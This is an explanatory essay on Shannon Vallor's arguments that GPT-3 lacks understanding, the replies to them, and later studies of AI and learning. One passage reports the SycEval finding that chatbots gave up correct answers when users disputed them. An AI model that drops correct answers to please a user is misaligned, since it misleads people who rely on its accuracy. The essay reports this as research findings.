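# Shannon Vallor's "GPT-3 and the Missing Labor of Understanding" and "The Thoughts the Civilized Keep"

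## GPT-3 and the philosophers' symposium of July 2020

In two short essays, *GPT-3 and the Missing Labor of Understanding* and *The Thoughts the Civilized Keep* (2021), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that OpenAI's text-generating program GPT-3 does not understand anything. She describes understanding as a lifelong labor that people carry on together, and says that a program that starts afresh with each request takes no part in it. The first essay appeared in July 2020 on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, as part of *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. The second appeared six months later in the magazine Noema and adds the worry that people may lose the ability and the will to do this labor themselves.

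Vallor holds the Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, where she directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures. She has since published *The AI Mirror*, a book on related themes.

### How GPT-3 worked

GPT-3 was a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It generated text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A user supplied some text, called the prompt, and the model computed how probable each possible next token was. The software picked one, added it to the text, and repeated the process. A 500-word essay took several hundred such steps, with no separate stage for planning the whole.

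Training used the same prediction task on text that already existed. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusted the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 96 layers, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it. Its design had barely changed from that of its predecessor, GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with GPT-3's 570. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which the OpenAI team filtered down from 45 terabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and another collection of web pages.

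GPT-3's size gave it an ability that surprised people: it could continue a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt. Given some clumsy English sentences, each followed by a corrected version, it could correct a new sentence. Brown and colleagues found that it answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction in the prompt, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training, and thought the answer might differ from task to task.

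Ordinary use did not change GPT-3's weights, so what a user typed could affect the output only while it was in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account when it produces its next word. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. The model could use its own earlier sentences if they were still in the window, but it had no persistent memory, meaning stored records of earlier sessions that a system can consult in later ones. A user who came back the next day with the same question would find the model in the same state.

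Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, reported that its longer samples sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence, contradicted themselves and included non sequiturs. The model had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did little better than guessing on some tests that require comparing two sentences, for instance to judge whether one implies the other. The researchers also wrote that a model trained only on text, without video or physical interaction, lacks a great deal of context about the world, and they suggested adding images and training on human feedback. OpenAI's own paper therefore already contained much of what critics would point to that summer, along with the finding that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

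### Nine philosophers on one program

Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher then at the University of York and Harvard, edited the Daily Nous symposium and wrote one of its nine contributions. She presented them as brief thoughts, written on very short notice to start a discussion, so it would be unfair to read any of them, including Vallor's, as a worked-out theory.

Several contributors wrote about subjects other than understanding. Zimmermann wrote about the social biases that GPT-3 picks up from its training text, and C. Thi Nguyen about the crude measures of success that companies would use to train machine artists. Regina Rini described the model as a statistical abstract of millions of minds. Henry Shevlin, who had used it to simulate an interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, found himself wanting to comfort the simulation when it began to sound frightened, even though he did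 not believe anyone was there.

Others came closer to Vallor's question. Justin Khoo held that bots speak only as parrots do, since they have no thoughts they aim to share. Carlos Montemayor tied language to creatures that have needs and attend to things together in a shared environment. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI and co-authored the GPT-3 paper, declined to say whether the model understands until someone gives a more precise account of understanding. She observed that it has no stable identity or set of beliefs across contexts. It will write in praise of science when prompted as Sarah, who likes science, and against it when prompted as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

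David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, made the most open-minded contribution. He thought GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence because it could do a wide range of things without special training. For example, it could solve a type of letter puzzle from his student days. Told that *abc* becomes *abd* and asked what *iijjkk* becomes, it gave the sensible answer *iijjll*. Copycat, a program that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spent years writing for these puzzles, was still better at them, but nobody had built GPT-3 to solve them. Chalmers granted GPT-3 at least a weak form of intelligence, if judged by behavior, and did not rule out some very simple consciousness. He doubted that it was an agent, since it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text.

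He did not commit himself on whether GPT-3 understands anything. He thought it might only be linking meaningless symbols, because it never connects its words to perception or action. But he expected systems like this to force philosophers to "fragment and re-engineer" the concept of understanding, after which the question might have several answers. He also thought engineers might overcome the limits of language models by combining them with other mechanisms.

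Vallor answered the same question with an unqualified no, both for GPT-3 and for its "next, more powerful version". *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, Zimmermann's summary of the symposium for a Princeton policy blog, places the two answers one after the other. The answers differ in substance as well as confidence, because a camera and a robot arm would partly address Chalmers's difficulty but would not by themselves give a system the history of its own that Vallor thinks is missing. She allows that a nonliving mechanism could in principle produce understanding, but thinks GPT-3 contains no such mechanism. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who replied in the comments, thought that several contributors had made the model's inner workings sound much simpler than they are.

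### Where Vallor's ideas come from

Vallor complained that AI researchers in 2020 had stopped asking their field's hardest question, and she directed them back to the work of Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus, an American philosopher, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a revised version, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, twenty years later. He criticized programs that ran on facts and rules programmers had written in by hand, arguing that everyday intelligence does not consist of facts and rules. People know how to behave in a restaurant without consulting a list, and any list would need further rules for when each item applies, which would need rules in turn. He thought this regress stops at the skills and habits that a person has from having a body and growing up among others.

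Unlike the programs of 1972, GPT-3 does not rely on rules that people wrote, and it handles many situations that those programs could not. This somewhat weakens Dreyfus's case, and Vallor concedes that his books offer "soft targets for legitimate criticism". But she keeps his insistence that a machine can perform well without understanding.

Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the school of philosophy that starts from experience as people live it. Edmund Husserl founded it around 1900, and Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty carried it on. In this tradition, a "world" is the web of people, things, times and places that have meaning for someone who lives among them, rather than the sum of physical objects. Heidegger's example was a hammer. It is for driving nails, the nails hold boards, the boards make a house, and the house keeps somebody dry. A being that knew only the hammer's weight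 and shape would not know what a hammer is. When Vallor writes that GPT-3's output is not anchored to a world, she means a world in this sense. In a footnote she recommends Husserl and Merleau-Ponty to AI researchers, along with the American philosophers William James and W. V. O. Quine.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2022) later used a similar idea in *Inside the Mind of an AI*. She observed that GPT-3 connects "tree" with bark, leaves and roots but has never encountered a tree, whereas a child learns the word "cup" while its mother holds a cup to its mouth. Hayles argued for a middle position rather than concluding that the model understands nothing.

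Vallor's other footnote points to *The Shape of Actions* (1998) by Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who divide actions into two kinds. In a mimeomorphic action, the form of the behavior is what counts. Marching is Vallor's example: to march is to make those movements, and a machine that makes them has done what the marcher does. A polimorphic action gets its identity from its meaning in a particular society, so that very different behaviors can count as the same action. Apologizing would be a case. A letter can do it, or a bunch of flowers, or turning up to help someone move house, and which of them will do depends on who has hurt whom. (Vallor prints the two words as "mimeographic" and "polymorphic"; the spellings here are Collins and Kusch's own.)

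She says only that this distinction is related to hers, which seems wise, because GPT-3 fits it awkwardly. The model produces endless variations on a form, whereas a marching soldier repeats a fixed one. Vallor objects that GPT-3 varies the look of an essay without understanding what an essay is for.

### The essay on machine consciousness

Her example of this is a text that GPT-3 produced when Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, prompted it to write on the question "Can AI be conscious?" In the 2020 essay, Vallor says the text reverses its position every few sentences. In 2021, she mentions "laughable contradictions" in text presented as sincere and studied belief. She doesn't quote a sentence from it in either essay, but her descriptions are plausible because they match faults that OpenAI's own researchers had reported.

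A rambling essay on consciousness is fair evidence of what GPT-3 often did, but weaker evidence of what it could not do. The software chooses each token partly by chance, so the same prompt gives a different text each time, and small changes of wording can matter a great deal. Arram Sabeti, an early user, demonstrated this in *GPT-3* (2020) by running four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each. He concluded that when GPT-3 fails at a task, the failure shows only that this prompt did not work.

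Millière got better results at least once. *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), his article for the magazine Nautilus, describes how he used a GPT-3 service to produce an essay about GPT-3 itself. Colleagues thought it could pass for a first-year undergraduate's work and earn a decent grade, though he had done some cherry-picking over several trials. His verdict fell between Chalmers's and Vallor's. He thought that whether GPT-3 understands depends largely on how much the word "understand" is taken to require. In his view, GPT-3 has no goals or beliefs behind its sentences and no concern for truth, but it may have acquired a semantic competence of its own.

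### The "replies" from GPT-3

Within days people were feeding the symposium to the model, and Daily Nous added excerpts from four of the results under the heading of replies by GPT-3. Few readers could do the same, since OpenAI was giving access only to selected testers, among them the writer Gwern Branwen, whose *GPT 3* recounts experiments from June 2020. The public saw only what those users chose to post, and Daily Nous disclosed that the user had usually run a prompt a few times and picked the best output.

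The excerpting was a second round of selection. In the first reply, as Daily Nous printed it, a computer reads a paper about thinking and is unsettled to find its own thought process described there. But the complete text, which a user called sidedwards reposted as *GPT-3 on philosophers*, wrongly credits Google DeepMind with building GPT-1, which OpenAI built. It then drifts into science fiction, in which the computer goes without food and sleep, stops thinking, and immediately afterward thinks about everything.

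In another reply, which became a small internet joke, GPT-3 denies at length that it is conscious or can feel anything, then ends by explaining that it is answering only "to defend my honor". Hayles took the slip as a sign of what she calls fragility of reference, the weak connection between the model's words and the things they stand for, though she had not seen the prompt and allowed that it might be responsible. It probably was, at least partly, because the prompt stated that GPT-3 had written a rebuttal to people who argued that it was conscious, and an offended denial is a natural way to continue such a text. In another run of the same prompt, GPT-3 repeated, line after line, that it was a neural network and not self-aware, and in a third it wrote that it was sentient and thanked its creators.

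Chalmers joined in. A reader asked him in the comments whether GPT-3's parameter count was really evidence of consciousness, and he put the question to GPT-3 two or three times before it gave answers he could endorse. He posted those answers with his own remarks in brackets, marking the point he considered key.

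## The 2020 argument that understanding is a labor, and the replies to it

Vallor gives her reason for denying that GPT-3 understands in a few sentences of the 2020 essay, and she never sets it out formally. It comes to four steps:

1. Understanding is a lifelong labor that people carry on together, as they build and repair the connections that make sense of their world.
2. Taking part in a labor of this kind requires a history, since each day's work starts from what earlier work has left.
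3. GPT-3 has no history of this kind. It produces every text anew, "untethered to its previous efforts".
4. GPT-3 therefore takes no part in the labor, and so does not understand.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, and the third was close to true of GPT-3, since ordinary use left its weights unchanged. The first step needs the most defending, because Vallor could seem to be defining understanding so that machines are bound to lack it. She anticipates this objection and denies that she is "moving the goalposts". She argues that the labor "does something, without which intelligence fails". Someone who understands a subject can make new connections within it that hold up when other people question them or when that person acts on them. Vallor uses GPT-3's failures as evidence of what happens without this labor.

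Her main example is the essay on machine consciousness that Millière had GPT-3 write, in which GPT-3 kept reversing its position. A person writing such an essay tries to reach one position and expects to defend it to people they know. Vallor says GPT-3 did neither and only imitated the behavior of writing an essay.

This supports her claim about function better than it supports the third step. Unless the essay was too long for GPT-3's context window, the model contradicted earlier sentences that it still had available. Losing all trace of earlier sessions cannot explain why it reversed itself within one page. On Vallor's account, GPT-3 must also have lacked any aim of keeping to a position, and adding a memory would not give it that aim.

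### What the 2021 version changes

Vallor repeated most of this in 2021 and added two comparisons. She likened the way GPT-3 arrives at each answer to being flung onto the flanks of Mount Everest by a catapult. She also compared its essay to a songbird's imitation of a human lullaby, and a person's essay to a new father singing, perhaps out of tune, the lullaby his mother sang to him.

The comparisons suggest different shortcomings. Someone catapulted onto Everest would be in trouble at the next step, which implies that GPT-3's lack of understanding will show in what it does. The bird, however, may well sing the tune better than the father. It has no part in the history that makes the tune a lullaby, but nobody could tell that by listening.

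Vallor also cut her forecast that GPT-3's next, more powerful version would fail in the same ways, and the sentence allowing that something other than animal mechanisms could in principle do the work of understanding. She had not changed her mind about the second point, since she still allows in the 2021 essay that machines may one day join people "in the domain of understanding".

In 2020 Vallor called the labor of understanding a component of intelligence, without which intelligence fails. In 2021 she made a smaller but more important edit, calling it a component of human intelligence, without which "our intelligence" fails. The new wording leaves room for a machine that succeeds by other means.

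Alberto Romero, who writes the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, found Vallor's idea refreshing. He also agreed with the usual objections that language models have no model of the world or cannot get from the form of words to their meaning. Graham Attwell recommended the newsletter on the education site Pontydysgu and reprinted Vallor's passage along with Romero's praise. Zimmermann's summary for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) quotes the same passage but omits the sentence about having no history, which connects Vallor's definition to GPT-3.

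### Labor as process and as effort

The blogger Idiomdrottning, in *Re: The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, agrees that GPT-3 was a very long way from understanding, but calls Vallor's argument for this "empty semantics". Idiomdrottning objects that "labor" can mean either a process that happens over time or an effort that someone makes. A process has a history even if it takes no effort. Idiomdrottning thinks Vallor confuses the two senses and so treats a point about time as a point about effort.

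This objection does not defeat the four-step argument, because the conclusion still follows if "continuing process" replaces "labor" throughout. It is a bigger problem for the 2021 essay, where Vallor treats the ease with which GPT-3 wrote as a sign that it did not understand. She writes that it "did not need to struggle". But fluent readers understand a newspaper without struggling. Vallor can answer that they struggled years before, when they learned to read. If so, we can't judge whether GPT-3 understood by how easily it wrote, and we have to ask what happened earlier.

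Idiomdrottning preferred an explanation from a reader called jmcbray, who said that GPT-3 has only a model of language, whereas people also have a model of the world. This is one of the usual objections, which Romero accepted but found less refreshing than Vallor's. It has the advantage of not depending on a definition of labor.

### Adding a memory

If GPT-3's problem was that it started afresh each time, engineers could give it a memory. Buckner proposed this within days, in a long comment on the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues. He suggested either a separate module to store important events from the model's earlier interactions, or a written account of itself that the model would continually update and use in every later prediction.

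Buckner also thought that GPT-3 could already repair a misunderstanding within one conversation. He imagined a user who writes that he is sad about Bob's death, that he talked to Bob daily, and that they used to play Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 answers that Bob was a great man, and the user replies that Bob was his dog. The model now gives the earlier word "Frisbee" more weight than "talked", so what it writes next suits a dog. Buckner couldn't test this because he had no access to GPT-3, but the example is a fair description of how such models use their context. It also looks like a small case of what Vallor calls repairing the bonds of sense.

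The education writer Stephen Downes (2023), in *Understanding is not an act but a Labor*, made the same point about memory after reading Attwell's post, noting that people had already built versions of GPT-3 that remembered earlier interactions. He described Vallor's argument as "another a priori argument telling us what AI cannot do" and replied that an AI could in principle perform the labor of understanding. Vallor had said so herself in 2020, but the extract Downes quotes ends before that point, which may be why he missed it.

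Experts were evenly divided on the closely related question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51% agreed that such a model could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense.

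Both critics add that GPT-3 never started from nothing. Idiomdrottning compares it to a tape that one can rewind but that can go somewhere new each time, and points out that nobody has to repeat the enormous work of training it. Downes calls the model a snapshot of a long training history. He says that objecting to its lack of memory is like objecting that a book cannot learn, which is true but irrelevant given what produced the book.

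They have a point. The weights carry the results of all that training, so "untethered to its previous efforts" is too strong. But Downes's comparison to a book is odd, because when a book contains a great deal of understanding, we credit its author. Vallor would say that in GPT-3's case the authors are the millions of people whose writing it was trained on.

The second step faces a harder test when it is applied to people. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defense of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) advise anyone who proposes a requirement for thought to check first whether it would rule out some human beings. A person with severe amnesia may form no new memories, but she can follow a question and defend her answer for as long as the conversation lasts, and nobody concludes that she has stopped understanding.

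Vallor could reply that this person did decades of the labor before she fell ill, and that her family and friends still include her in it. That seems right, but it shows that Vallor cares about more than memory. The songbird example shows this too, since the bird has a memory and a life of its own and still does not know what a lullaby is. Vallor requires a history of living among others who share a world and hold each other to what they have said.

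Many chatbots now have persistent memory. Typically the software saves text notes and puts the relevant ones into the context window when the user returns. The model's weights do not change, so its memory of past conversations is stored only in these notes. As Vallor wrote it, the third step is false of these systems, because they have access to their previous efforts.

They can also work for much longer. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent that does a task of that length has to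 run things, find out what went wrong and go back to fix it, which is much more like climbing the mountain than like using the catapult.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) consider what such agents still lack. (Millière had prompted the essay, and Buckner had proposed the memory.) They report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built from a language model with added memory arguably qualify. But Butlin thinks that to have desires, a system must also have a coherent set of goals that it acquired through learning and uses in its practical reasoning. Most of these agents get their goals from their designers. Vallor's complaint about the essay was similar, since GPT-3 had a task but Millière was the one who wanted to achieve something with it.

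### Holding a position

Vallor expects that if someone understands a position, it will "hold steady" when other people question it. Researchers can test this more directly than whether a system has a world, although a good score on an ordinary test is weak evidence of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an earlier language model that did almost as well as people at picking the statement that fits an argument. A research group found that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When the group rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

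Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tried to get around this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The drop of about eleven points shows that some correct answers were unreliable. This result is only partly relevant to Vallor's argument, because 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which are a different problem from inconsistency.

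In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues applied the kind of pressure Vallor had in mind. They asked three chatbots, including GPT-4o, mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. In about 15% of cases a chatbot abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, and in about 44% it moved from a wrong answer to a correct one. A person who understands should also change their mind when wrong, so only the 15% figure reflects badly on the chatbots, particularly because challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make them abandon correct answers. These models are now old, and the results may not apply well to those of late 2026.

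Millière and Buckner note a similar problem for the idea that language models have beliefs. A model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, so it is hard to say which of them it believes. They also cite cases where models that solve advanced mathematical problems fail variations on the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. The evidence suggests that models still lose a position more easily than a person who knows the subject should, but hold it much better than GPT-3 did, and this improvement is the greater difficulty for Vallor.

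### If machines stop failing

Cappelen and Dever use the name "Game of Lacks" for arguments that a language model cannot have some mental feature because it lacks something necessary for it. Their two standard replies are that the model lacks the thing but does not need it to have the feature ("Not Needed"), and that the thing is necessary but the model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form ("Needed, But Present").

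They mention Vallor, but for a different argument, about whether a model that has only processed sentences can grasp what whiskey is. They discuss at length eight things a model might lack, but a history is not one of them, so they have not answered the two essays, though their replies can be extended to the essays fairly easily.

One version of "Needed, But Present" infers that ChatGPT does the labor from the evidence that it understands. Suppose we have strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and somebody objects that the killer must have owned a gun and Smith did not. If nobody has searched Smith's house, the sensible conclusion may be that he owned a gun. Likewise, if ChatGPT plainly understands our questions, and understanding requires a labor, then ChatGPT must be doing the labor. The argument depends on the premise that ChatGPT plainly understands us. Cappelen and Dever think we can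 see that it does just by using it, but Vallor thinks we see only competence.

They also object to treating a model's blunders as proof that it has no thoughts. Young children contradict themselves and wander off topic, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. When GPT-3 made terrible plans for rearranging toy blocks, it may have been unable to plan, or it may have planned and lost track of where the blocks were. Its essay is open to the same doubt, so one bad essay cannot support Vallor's 2021 claim that GPT-3's contradictions expose an inability to take part in the labor of understanding "altogether".

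Unlike many who argue that AI lacks something, Vallor says what the missing thing does, which is to her credit but also opens her claim to refutation. In 2020 she wrote that without the labor of understanding, intelligence fails in precisely the ways that GPT-3 failed. Current models seldom reverse their position every few sentences, and AI systems have since produced long mathematical proofs, which a single contradiction would invalidate. Either these systems are doing some of the labor, or work of this kind never required it.

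Vallor could accept that AI agents do some of this labor, since she never restricted it to animals. An agent that builds on its own notes and takes correction from people does part of what her first two steps describe. But she would then have to say how much labor is enough for understanding, and the lullaby suggests that she would consider most of what these agents do irrelevant.

Her best answer is that the performance never required the labor. In the 2021 essay, she objects to researchers who define understanding as competence at solving problems, arguing that they mistake an effect for its cause. Competence comes from understanding in people, but it may come from something else in a machine. She therefore expected better models, predicting "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence", her term for machine competence without thought.

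On this view, the labor of understanding is still needed, mostly before a test begins. Someone has to find machine consciousness worth asking about, see what an essay on it might achieve, and notice when the question needs changing. When METR and Kelly's team gave the models tasks, people had already decided what was worth doing and what would count as success.

This answer is consistent, but it means Vallor can no longer use the example both essays rely on most. If a system without understanding can hold a steady position, then GPT-3's failure to do so was poor evidence that it lacked understanding. The answer is also open to the objection Idiomdrottning calls "humanity of the gaps", that understanding will always turn out to be whatever machines cannot do yet. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether, once statistical methods match what human understanding can do, it would make more sense to speak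 of a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Vallor can reject that suggestion, because she uses "understanding" to mean the shared work rather than its results. But if she still wants to say that the work has an effect, she needs an example of what people achieve through it that a competent machine could not.

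## The 2021 essay on which thinking people should keep

About half of *The Thoughts the Civilized Keep* concerns people. The argument there does not depend on machines continuing to fail, and Vallor expects them to improve. She asks what people will still need to think about once machines can do most things without thinking, and whether people will still be able to do that thinking.

Vallor's title is a reply to her epigraph, a passage from *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) by the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead attacks the common advice that people should think about what they are doing. He argues that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking.

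### Whitehead's remark

Whitehead was writing about notation. Before Europeans adopted Arabic numerals, he said, even dividing whole numbers took the highest mathematical ability, and an ancient Greek mathematician would have been amazed by how many ordinary people can now do it. A good notation leaves the brain free for harder problems, and it can also lead to new ideas. Whitehead thought that whoever introduced the symbol 0 probably just wanted a mark to fill the empty place in a number like 50, and that the idea of zero as a number developed gradually from using the mark.

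Vallor grants that Whitehead is largely right, and that the great achievements of modern civilization would be impossible otherwise. She lived through the panic over calculators in schools, and she welcomes machines that free people for more sophisticated work. But calculators left people the job of forming and testing hypotheses. If machines take over that job too, and then social policy, politics and art, it is no longer obvious what people are saving their thinking for.

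Whitehead partly answered Vallor's question in a sentence just after the ones she quotes. "Operations of thought are like cavalry charges in a battle", he wrote, because they are limited in number, need fresh horses and should come only "at decisive moments". He valued thought as something scarce and wanted to save it for when it counts. But somebody still has to recognize the decisive moments, and people who never practice thinking will soon lose the ability.

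### Weak institutions and reliable machines

Vallor says that people have always been prone to stop thinking, which is why societies need schools, cultural institutions and democratic practices that support the shared labor of understanding. She argues that in this century many countries cut funding for these institutions and practices and treated them as less valuable, for the sake of public austerity and private profit, and that most of the damage came before GPT-3.

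As unreliable programs like GPT-3 give way to better ones, Vallor expects machines to look like a more attractive source of "prudent decision-making and governance", particularly if the alternative is a public full of conspiracy theorists. She thinks that if warnings about AI "taking over" have any basis, it is this attraction. Machines could do so without understanding more than people do, because people would have let their own understanding lapse. She lists vaccines, sustainable farming, the rule of law and human rights among the things that depend on past labors of understanding, and doubts that people can rely on that past work for long.

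The story is plausible, but Vallor offers very little evidence for it. She gives no figures on education budgets and no comparison with an earlier period when public understanding was supposedly better. She also leaves out the premise that people keep the ability to understand something only by using it. Without that premise, if a reliable machine makes good decisions about vaccines, it doesn't follow that people will lose the ability to understand them. Vallor added the premise in a 2024 lecture, and researchers have since tested something close to it.

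### Extremists and GPT-3s in conversation

Vallor's main example of the decline is online extremism. Noema published the essay in February 2021, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol. She says extremist communities bear a "disturbing resemblance" to what one might expect from several similarly trained GPT-3s talking to each other. Such programs would continue one another's text with nothing from outside to correct them. She sees rote repetition, incoherence and a failure to separate fact from fantasy in these communities, and she thinks their members become less and less able to share an understanding of the real world with outsiders.

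The comparison is a problem for Vallor's account of understanding. People on a conspiracy forum have a history together. They work hard to connect events, patch the theory when a prediction fails, and hold each other to it. This looks a lot like building and repairing the connections that make sense of a world. If it isn't understanding, then shared labor is not enough, and the labor must also be open to correction by something outside the group. Vallor seems to assume this when she mentions the real world and outsiders, but she does not include it in her definition.

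The economist Cameron Harwick (2020) had made a similar comparison six months earlier, in *What Computer-Generated Language Tells Us About Our Own Ideological Thinking*, and explained how the resemblance might come about. Like Idiomdrottning's reader jmcbray, he thinks that GPT-3 models only language while people also model the world, but he adds that people can lapse into GPT-3's way of working. A person in the grip of an ideology stops trying to predict what will happen and starts trying to predict text, above all the text that will win the group's approval. The person doesn't notice the change because producing the right words brings the same feeling of insight as being right. Harwick thinks unmotivated students do much the same when they imitate a course's language to get a good grade.

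As a remedy, Harwick wants people to hold several values that can check one another, such as justice and mercy, whereas Vallor wants stronger institutions. There is no reason not to have both. *How GPT-3 Can Make Us More Human*, a post from the same month by the Psychology of Technology Institute, quoted Harwick's argument but came closer to Vallor's view. It suggested that people escape this kind of thinking partly through commitments that others can hold them to over time.

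### The companion editorial

Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, presented the essay to readers the week it appeared, in *AI Makes Us Less Intelligent And More Artificial*. He praised its argument but changed it by calling understanding "uniquely human". Vallor describes understanding as part of "what we share with other beings", in a sentence Gardels quotes, and allows that machines may one day take part in it.

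Gardels also gives a different cause from Vallor's. He says daily contact with digital technology trains people to think like algorithms. He has some support in Vallor's line that people "act more like GPT-3 every day", but she blames the neglect of institutions and says people were vulnerable to unthinking long before computers. Gardels's account implies that people should spend less time with algorithms, but if Vallor is right, that will not help much unless someone also funds schools.

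His own example fits her version better. Facebook's oversight board had just overturned the removal of posts in four of the five cases it reviewed. One post quoted the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels to compare him to Donald Trump, and an algorithm had wrongly classified an educational image about breast cancer as pornography. The board members supplied the missing context, which is the sort of work Vallor wants institutions to do.

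### Which thoughts?

Vallor complains that researchers now neglect the question of what thought is for, or treat the answer as obvious. Idiomdrottning replies that this is "not true at all", and that thinkers from Zhuang Zhou and Bodhidharma to Albert Camus have asked the question. Vallor could answer that she meant contemporary cognitive scientists and AI researchers, although she gives no examples of them neglecting it.

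The more interesting disagreement is whether thought needs a purpose. Idiomdrottning finds human existence precious because it is useless, and quotes the Buddhist phrase "chop wood, carry water". On this view, a machine can't make thinking pointless by being better at it. That may well comfort someone who fears being surpassed, but it doesn't address Vallor's worry about vaccines and courts, which need looking after even if thinking is its own reward.

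Vallor ends the essay by repeating the question in her title, and she never says which thoughts to keep. Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, do not cite her, but they offer one way to choose. They point out that losing a skill is not always harmful. London cab drivers memorize 25,000 streets, but drivers with a phone get around well without doing so. They argue that people have a duty to keep the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, because someone who hands over that judgment is no longer the author of their own life. They base this duty on Immanuel Kant's view that people must respect the capacity to set one's own ends, in themselves and in others.

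By this test, a student may leave spelling and travel reports to a machine, but should write her own paper on whether it is wrong to eat meat. The test is usable, but it covers less thinking than Vallor wants to protect. A person can choose her goals thoughtfully without knowing how a vaccine works. Most people are in this position, and it does no harm as long as enough others do know.

Vallor returned to Whitehead and to her own question in *In a Mirror, Dimly*, her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh on 23 October 2024 (Edinburgh Futures Institute, *Inaugural Lecture of Professor Shannon Vallor*, 2024). Answering a question from the audience, she suggested a default rule that people should do a task themselves unless they have a reason to give it to AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, passes because it solved a problem that might have taken people decades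 or centuries. The rule requires people to justify using AI, but it does not establish which thoughts are worth keeping when a machine could have them faster.

The lecture's larger addition is that thinking is a skill people acquire and keep by practice. Vallor returned to her image of the catapult, which now throws a robot to the top of the mountain. A person who rides up on the robot's back "learns squat about the mountain" and is no better prepared for the next one. She worried especially about students, citing an article in The Atlantic about professors whose students seem unable to finish a book. She feared that AI would let students skip both the reading and the essay. She also blamed phones and social media for filling every empty moment, which brings her closer to Gardels than she was in 2021.

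### What happens to people who practice with AI

If Vallor is right about practice, people who let an AI do their work should do worse when they have to work alone. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the largest controlled test so far, which took place at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which either worked much like ChatGPT or had safeguards to protect learning.

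In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that after they took the chatbots away, students who had practiced with the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had one. These students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The version with safeguards largely prevented this, so the harm came from how students used the AI and not simply from having it.

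Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller experiment with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then all of them took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as 17%, but it is closer to 15%. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

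Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
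| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The differences are striking, but the groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own way of working, so the people who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. Still, Vallor's lecture would lead us to expect this pattern. Two people who pasted in the AI's code got the best scores, apparently because they then worked out what it did.

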